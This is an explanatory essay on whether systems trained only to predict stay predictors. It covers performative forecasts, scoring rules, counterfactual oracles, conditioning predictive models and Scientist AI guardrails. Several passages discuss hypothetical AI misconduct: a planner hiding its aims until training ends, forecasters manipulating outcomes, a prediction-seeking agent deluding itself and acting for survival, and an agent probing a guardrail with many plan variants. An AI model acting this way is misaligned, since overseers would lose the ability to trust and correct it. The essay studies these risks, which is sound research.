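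Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet train a language model from scratch on reward. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, choosing tokens at random would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{46}$ attempts. They suggest starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols and moving gradually towards language, but recognise that what a model learns on such tasks may not carry over to language.

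### Unfamiliar programming languages

To show that current models reason poorly on unfamiliar problems, Han and colleagues asked them to write simple programs in Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Befunge, in which the program runs around a two-dimensional grid. The instructions included the rules of the language and examples. OpenAI's o1, the only model they identify as having had extensive reward training for reasoning, did far better than the others in Brainfuck. It wrote a program to copy five characters 95% of the time, while no other model exceeded 9%. But it wrote a program to sort a list of five items only 1% of the time, and no model could write a factorial program in Befunge.

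Newer models have the same weakness when they can only write an answer. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 problems in five such languages. The best models solved all of the problems in Python, but only between 0% and 11% in the unfamiliar languages.

The picture changed when the models could act. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let them edit files, run programs as often as they liked and make up to three submissions per problem. Across four of the languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. The two papers together give GPT-5.4's results in Brainfuck under four conditions:

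| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write one answer from the documentation | 2 |
| Revise its answer up to five times after seeing the errors | 5 |
| Run programs freely, but write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Run programs freely and use other languages | 79 |

When given full freedom, the strongest models mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, which failed. Without being told to, it then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-character output passed every test.

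These results weaken the argument that poor performance in unfamiliar programming languages shows a limit in models trained first on prediction. The same model went from solving 2 problems to solving 79 without further training, so its low score came largely from having to answer without trying anything out. A human programmer would also struggle to write Brainfuck without running it. However, the detour through Python fits Han and colleagues' argument that the models' skill is tied to familiar forms.

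Tools alone weren't enough. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same freedom but solved only 4 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12. A written description of the successful strategy didn't help Sonnet, but a small library of working Python code for building generators raised its score to 64. The experiments can't show how much of the strongest models' ability came from prediction and how much from reward, because they compare finished models that differ in many other ways.

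### Reward for better prediction

Other researchers have added reward to the first stage while keeping prediction as the task. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have a model reason before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text, and reward it if the prediction is correct. The text supplies the answers, so nobody has to write or mark problems. The researchers report that this improves next-token accuracy and gives a better starting point for later reward training. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that the method takes a lot of computation and needs a base model that can already reason.

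*RLP* (2025) applies a similar method in the last phase of pretraining. The model writes a short chain of thought before predicting the text that follows, and the reward is how much information the thought adds. For example, a thought that raises the probability of the correct next token from 20% to 40% adds one bit. This gives a reward at every point in the text, even where there is no right-or-wrong answer to check. The method raised a small model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and science by 19%.

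Both methods differ from what Han and colleagues want, because the reward still measures accuracy. The gains support Byrnes's view that a predictor benefits from trial and error with its thoughts, but they are not evidence that it needs an outer goal.

### Text written by people with goals

None of these experiments can settle whether prediction alone produces goal pursuit, because language models learn from text written by people who were pursuing goals. Ortega and colleagues describe the web as full of the actions of other agents. A worked solution on a mathematics forum records someone's attempt to reach a goal, as does a game between chess masters. When a base model solves a problem once in 256 tries, one could conclude that prediction was enough, or equally that the model learned to reproduce goal pursuit that people had already done.

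Distillation shows the same ambiguity more clearly. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested learned by predicting the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned from reward. The distilled model needed only prediction to acquire those solutions, but they existed because a system had earlier tried many approaches and kept those that worked.

Decision Transformer's random walks on a graph are better evidence on this point, because the walks weren't aimed at the goal. The model still produced the shortest paths, so the goal pursuit can't have come from imitating people who had goals. It came from labelling each step with its return-to-go (the total reward from that step onward) and asking for a high one. This worked because the graph was small, each move had a certain result, and random walks often found short routes. There is no comparable test for language, since random strings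 of words almost never contain a proof.

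## Whether a system trained only to predict stays a predictor

People who condition a predictor on success are using it to pursue their own goals, and they usually assume it has none. That assumption would be wrong if training for accuracy produced a system that has accuracy as a goal. Such a system might act to make the world easier to predict. Whether training produces one depends on exactly what it rewards, and the effect of the reward is easiest to see when a forecast influences the event it predicts.

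### A forecast that changes its own odds

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast $p$ of the chance that a bank will suffer a run. The higher the forecast, the more readers withdraw their money, so the true chance is

$$q=0.2+0.6\,p.$$

This is a *performative prediction*, meaning one that changes the probability of what it predicts. Only a forecast of 0.5 is self-consistent, because it makes the true chance 0.5 as well. The expected squared error of a forecast is

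$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the error that would remain even if the newspaper published the true chance, because the event is random. The second comes from publishing the wrong chance.

| Forecast | True chance of a run | Error from randomness | Error from the wrong chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
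| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The total is $0.2+0.2\,p(1-p)$, so the self-consistent forecast has the highest expected error. A forecaster that minimises its error, allowing for its own influence, will publish 0 or 1. Either forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, but its expected error is lower because publishing it makes the bank's fate more predictable. The two forecasts have the same expected error, so the forecaster has no preference between them, although a run is four times as likely under one as under the other.

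Now suppose the newspaper refits its forecast to what happened at similar banks after the last one. If it starts at 0.9, runs occur 74% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.74, and the one after that is about 0.64. Each refit removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5, so after ten refits the forecast is within a quarter of a percentage point of 0.5. Refitting reduces the error from publishing the wrong probability, but it doesn't favor forecasts that make the outcome less random.

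*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines these two kinds of forecast in general terms. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that result from using it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower expected loss when each is scored on the data that its own use produces. In the bank example, 0.5 is stable, and 0 and 1 are optimal.

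Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. For squared error, the true chance must move by less than the forecast does, and here it moves by 0.6 times as much. Suppose instead that the central bank rescued every bank with a forecast of at least 50% and that all the others failed. With each retraining, the forecast would alternate between 0% and 100% forever, because no forecast would be stable.

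They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the influence is small. In a case like this one, the two forecasts can differ by at most twice the strength of the influence. An influence of 0.02 therefore keeps them within 4 percentage points, but at 0.6 the bound is 120 points, which is more than any two probabilities can differ.

### Whether a better score would restore honesty

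A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster its best expected score for reporting its true beliefs, provided the report can't affect the outcome. Examples include squared error and the log probability that developers use to train language models. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues ask whether some other rule would keep forecasters honest when their forecasts do affect the outcome.

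Changing the scoring rule mostly wouldn't keep a forecaster honest when its forecasts can influence the outcome. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still accurate once it has been made. Every strictly proper rule provably fails in some situations where only one forecast is self-consistent, because a different forecast gets the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast that is short of certainty is almost never self-consistent. For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can make the dishonesty as small as they like, but only with a rule under which accuracy matters exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. A system trained on such a rule might forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small, even if the designer knows such a limit.

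There may also be several honest forecasts. In a bank run that Oesterheld and colleagues describe, readers' reactions make forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all self-consistent. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected squared error of 0.09, so a forecaster judged only on accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that probably saves the bank. Refitting doesn't reliably lead to that forecast either, because the result depends on where the newspaper starts. If it starts slightly below 60%, it ends up at 10%, and if it starts slightly above, it ends up at 90%.

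*Using predictors in corrigible systems* argues that a perfectly calibrated predictor cannot pursue other goals, because doing so would bias its predictions. This is one of the main arguments for trusting predictors, but it has a gap because it explicitly sets aside self-fulfilling prophecies. In the bank run with three honest forecasts, a predictor with the goal of making the bank fail could publish the 90% forecast and still be perfectly calibrated.

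Checking a forecaster's record may not reveal its influence on the events it forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that one can find predictors that shape events and whose predictions are still computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. In the first bank example, a forecast of 0.5 would have a faultless record, even though it makes a run two and a half times as likely as a forecast of 0 would.

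### Postdiction

Most predictors avoid this problem during training because the answer already exists. Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* calls this *postdiction*, guessing something hidden that is already fixed. In its first stage of training, a language model guesses the next word of a text that somebody probably wrote years earlier. The guess can't change the word, so training doesn't reward guesses for being influential.

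Byrnes thinks that brains also learn mostly by postdiction. Someone who opens a package expecting a book and finds a screwdriver is surprised by light that has already reached their eyes. A traveller who thinks at 8:00 that the train will be early, and then arrives late, has made a prediction about something that hadn't happened yet. To learn from it, they would have to return to their 8:00 state of mind and work out what they should have thought, which people rarely manage. But a learner that gets better at postdiction also gets better at predicting the future, because it learns patterns that continue to hold.

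The protection is weaker when people act on a system's outputs and the results enter its later data. Byrnes imagines investors who secretly watch a system's predictions of share prices. They buy when it predicts a rise and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Their purchases push prices up, so the system is often wrong when it predicts a fall and rarely wrong when it predicts a rise, and it gradually stops predicting falls. Byrnes suggests either not acting on the predictions or including the purchases in the system's data, so that it can learn why prices rose.

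The share-price system drifts towards self-fulfilling forecasts in the same way that the newspaper drifts towards 0.5. This drift can cause harm, but the system doesn't search for influential forecasts or get better at finding them.

Whether a system stays a predictor also depends on how it is trained. Suppose a calculation happens to disturb the computer's memory and change the stored answer to match the system's prediction. Training by trial and error would keep and refine whatever caused this, because the measured loss fell. Backpropagation, the usual method for neural networks, calculates only how each parameter affects the loss through the intended calculation, which leaves out the effect of the disturbance. Byrnes therefore expects backpropagation to be as likely to remove whatever caused the disturbance as to keep it.

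### Selection that rewards influence

Selecting among predictors can bring back the incentive to influence events. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In their simplest test, a learner gains a little in each round by defecting, but does better in the next round if it has cooperated. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should always defect. With population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, the learners often came to cooperate. This method compared learners over several rounds, so it favoured those that had improved their own future circumstances.

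They found a similar effect in a simulated recommender system that learned to predict which articles users would click on. The system changed its users' interests more when its training included the outer loop. Moving the learners between environments reduced the effect, because a learner no longer benefited from its own influence.

The same could happen with bank forecasts. Suppose a company runs newspapers in a hundred towns and refits each town's forecast to local data. Every year it also replaces its least accurate forecasters with copies of its most accurate ones. Refitting pushes every forecast towards 0.5, while selection favours the forecasts nearest 0 or 1. The forecasts' final values depend on which effect is stronger.

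Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores whether such pressures could arise inside a single predictor. A company's staff argue about what their powerful prediction machine will do. An intern worries that there may be several self-fulfilling prophecies and that the machine will somehow have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's outputs towards what has happened, so it may never settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy. An economist compares the machine's parts to traders in a prediction market, who profit by knowing what others don't.

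The economist's comparison to a market is the most worrying. Under a logarithmic score, when an event happens, a trader who raised its probability from 90% to 99% earns about 0.14 bits, while one who raised it from 1% to 99% earns 6.6 bits. The easiest way to be right about an event that everyone else considers unlikely may be to cause it, so a market that rewards better forecasts can also reward traders for causing events that surprise other people. Demski has said that he doesn't confidently endorse any of his characters' views and partly meant the ending to suggest that none of them had got it right.

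### An agent that wants to be right

It is clearer what a system would do if it did want accuracy. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four idealised agents modelled on AIXI. One of them, the *prediction-seeking agent*, gets a point each time it correctly predicts its next input, and chooses actions to get as many points as it can. Each agent has access to a "delusion box", which can replace its observations of the world with anything the agent chooses.

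The prediction-seeking agent will use the box to make its inputs as simple as it wants, such as all zeros, because simple inputs are easy to predict. The reward-seeking agent also uses the box, but it needs to overwrite only its reward signal, so it can keep observing the world. The prediction-seeking agent has to stop observing the world, since any real observation might cause a prediction error. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible, has no lasting use for the box.

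The prediction-seeking agent can still be dangerous when it observes only zeros. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can alter the agent's program, the agent comes to resemble one whose only purpose is survival, because it can't collect points after somebody has changed it. They don't fully prove these claims. They also assume that the agent chooses actions to make its future predictions accurate, and it is disputed whether training a predictor would produce such an agent.

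### Whether the best predictor would plan

The LessWrong essay *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that a system trained only to predict might become a consequentialist. The essay uses this term for a system that pursues its objective across a wide range of possible actions without ignoring any route to it, including manipulating people or hacking its own hardware. It accepts that training on fixed data never rewards manipulation, but its argument is about what a system becomes when it is general enough to predict very difficult things.

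As the earlier argument from limited resources suggests, such a predictor has to choose what to attend to and which calculations to run. The essay estimates that it makes thousands of these decisions per second, and that training shapes all of them to serve accuracy. If the system later becomes able to break into other machines for more computing power, its habits would naturally generalise to using that ability for accuracy too. The essay calls this a default assumption and doesn't claim it must happen.

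A commenter objected that this misdescribes what training selects for. Suppose developers use a predictor $m$, and the world then produces data with distribution $P_m$. Training looks for a new predictor $\mu$ that minimises

$$L_m(\mu)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_m}\big[L(\mu(y),x)\big],$$

where $x$ is the truth, $y$ is the information available and $L$ is the error. It doesn't minimise $L_\mu(\mu)$, the error of $\mu$ in the world that $\mu$ itself would bring about, because it makes no adjustment for how $\mu$ would change the data. In the bank example, a forecaster that publishes 0 sees runs at a fifth of banks. Training then moves its forecast up towards 0.2, although its total error would be lower if it stayed at 0. If part of a predictor began to sacrifice accuracy now to make later predictions easier, training would weaken that part, and nothing would compensate for the loss.

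The commenter suggested that training comes closer to minimising the difference between a predictor's error and the lowest error possible in the world it has created. For the newspaper, this difference is the error from publishing the wrong chance, which is zero at 0.5. The essay's defender replied that a system could also minimise the difference by filling the world with noise, so that no predictor could beat a random guess. The commenter answered that training wouldn't lead there, because while any pattern remained in the noise, training would reward the system for learning the pattern, not for destroying it.

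The defender's main reply was that a capable planner might behave exactly like a predictor with no aims of its own during training, so training could not be used to distinguish them. Before the planner understood its situation, it wouldn't know how to do anything but predict. After that, it would hide its aims until its outputs could affect the world.

The commenter thought the same reasoning would also support conclusions nobody accepts, such as that a system could predict properly in training and then display a picture of a paperclip forever. The hidden planner also has to develop gradually, and an early version would sometimes wrongly conclude that training was over. Its predictions would then get worse, and training would suppress it.

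The point about early mistakes is strong, but the paperclip comparison isn't quite fair. Predicting well doesn't make a system more likely to display paperclips, whereas the essay claims that a good predictor must already be good at choosing means to an end. The question is whether learning to plan its own calculations teaches a system most of what it needs to plan in the world.

The same question comes up in the comments on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*. Byrnes expects a good postdictor to search among ways of processing its data, and he considers this harmless as long as it chooses calculations only for their effects inside the algorithm. He has a low-confidence hunch that training won't lead it to choose calculations for their effects on the outside world, because doing this a little wouldn't improve its score. A commenter replied that such planning could arise without being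 rewarded, if the simplest program that fits the data happens to plan. Byrnes answered that a program unable to plan in the real world would be simpler and just as accurate. He conceded that this might be wrong if a program that can build models and search over strategies needs nothing extra to plan in the real world, and the commenter said that this was basically the objection.

No theorem settles the question. The argument from gradient descent is a good reason to expect that an ordinary predictor trained on fixed data won't gradually learn to manipulate anyone. It is a weaker reason to expect this of a very capable predictor, because accuracy on fixed data is no evidence of what a system will do once its outputs can affect the world.

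### Predicting a world without the prediction

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed removing the incentive to influence readers with a *counterfactual oracle*, a system that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Its designers withhold some of its answers at random and score it only on those, so influencing readers cannot raise its score.

Suppose the bank would have a 30% chance of a run if no forecast were published. The oracle should answer 30%. If the newspaper prints this, the true chance becomes 38%, so the forecast is accurate only for a world in which nobody reads it. Readers would need to adjust for its effect themselves.

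The discussion under *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* raises other difficulties. An oracle that also optimized its accuracy on later questions might use its answers to make those questions easier, so it has to be *myopic*, optimizing only its present prediction. The people in the world it predicts would notice that their oracle had returned nothing, and might behave oddly as a result. Someone might read half an answer before the oracle had finished it. Byrnes adds that a supposedly secret answer could leak, and considers postdiction safer for this reason.

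### From forecasts to choices

A forecaster can't be useful without influencing the people who use its forecasts. If they use the forecasts to choose what to do, it needs to forecast what would happen under each option, and this gives it a new reason to be dishonest.

Suppose the courier asks a forecaster about the road, where the true chance of an on-time delivery is 60%, and about a muddy footpath, where it is 10%. The courier takes whichever route has the higher forecast, and the forecaster's penalty is its squared error on that route. If the forecaster reports the true chances, the courier takes the road and the expected penalty is 0.24. If it instead gives 5% for the road and 10% for the footpath, the courier takes the footpath and the expected penalty is 0.09. The false forecast for the road goes undetected because no one takes the road.

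*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reviews earlier responses to this problem. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a decision-maker who uses a forecaster's conditional predictions in this way can't be sure of taking the best action. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that the forecasts will be accurate if the decision-maker sometimes picks at random from all the options, but then the courier has to use the footpath on some days. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that the problem disappears if the expert chooses the action and is paid in proportion to how well it turns out. But this gives the expert the courier's goal, so prediction is no longer separate from goal pursuit.

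*Joint Scoring Rules* instead uses several predictors that compete in a zero-sum game. If each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's, sending the courier down the predictable footpath improves both accuracies equally, so neither score rises. The paper argues that this overcomes the impossibility result without randomising. It removes the incentive to prefer predictable outcomes, though the predictors still have an incentive to win.

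### Conditioning predictive models

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes getting useful work from a predictor by asking it what one would observe in a suitable situation. For example, a user could condition the model on a researcher starting a project and ask for the researcher's results a year later. The model would have to work out what the researcher did during that year, and its answer might contain a real discovery.

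"Conditioning Predictive Models" treats a language model as predicting the view from a camera. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into text in the training data. The user can condition only on what the camera shows. A user who asks for a future in which a camera shows a diamond still in its vault may get one in which a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture in front of the lens.

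Another danger is that the model may predict what an AI system would write instead of what a human would. Suppose AI systems write 1% of research papers in some future year, and an AI-written paper is 50 times as likely as a human one to contain a certain breakthrough. If a paper contains the breakthrough, the chance that an AI system wrote it is $50/149$, or about 34%. If that system would have hidden something harmful in the paper, an accurate prediction of the paper will contain it too. The risk grows as users ask for more impressive results. Hubinger and colleagues recommend choosing conditions that make a human author likely, and they expect this approach to produce results only slightly beyond human ability.

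All of this assumes that the model remains a predictor, and Hubinger and colleagues also assume that it is myopic. A model that instead cared about its accuracy over a whole page might keep repeating one word, because that would make the rest of the page easy to predict. Hubinger and colleagues list several other things a trained language model could be, including an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy and one that deceives its developers to gain power. They think training is more likely to produce a predictor than most safe designs, because prediction is a simple objective. Anyone persuaded by the argument about generality will be less confident of this.

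It is also unclear how much of this applies after reward training. In some circumstances, training on human feedback with a penalty for moving away from the original model is equivalent to conditioning that model, but Hubinger and colleagues are uncertain whether the resulting models are best described as predictors. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* notes that such fine-tuning made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated on a test of general knowledge. This suggests that the model was no longer simply predicting, though it isn't evidence of hidden goals.

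### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a different kind of predictor, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have a world model that generates theories to explain its data, and an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would consider many theories at once, so it stays uncertain where the evidence is unclear.

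Scientist AI differs from conditioning mainly in that it would explain what people write instead of imitating it. If a salesman's letter claims that a bridge is safe, a language model continues the letter as the salesman would. Scientist AI should explain why he made the claim, perhaps because he earns a commission, and give its own estimate of whether the bridge is safe. This would avoid the problem of predicting a malicious author, because users would ask about the world instead of requesting a document.

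Bengio and colleagues suggest two uses for Scientist AI. It could help human scientists by proposing hypotheses and predicting the results of experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for a separate AI agent that pursues a goal. Scientist AI would only predict how likely each action the agent proposes is to cause serious harm, and the action would be blocked if that probability were too high.

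A guardrail has to withstand an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve. If it approves 1% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that submits a hundred versions of a harmful plan has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The guardrail's designers also can't easily learn from the actions it blocks, because they never see whether those actions would have caused harm.

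Using a predictor to choose the best of many actions is riskier. A commenter on *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* pointed out that operators could list possible actions, ask an oracle to predict how well each would score on some measure, and carry out the one with the highest predicted score. Together they would maximise expected utility, with the oracle supplying the probabilities $P$ and the operators supplying the utility function $U$, even if the oracle had no goals. The commenter thought this might not be very dangerous while people wrote the list, but expected them to eventually work out how to have the oracle write it.
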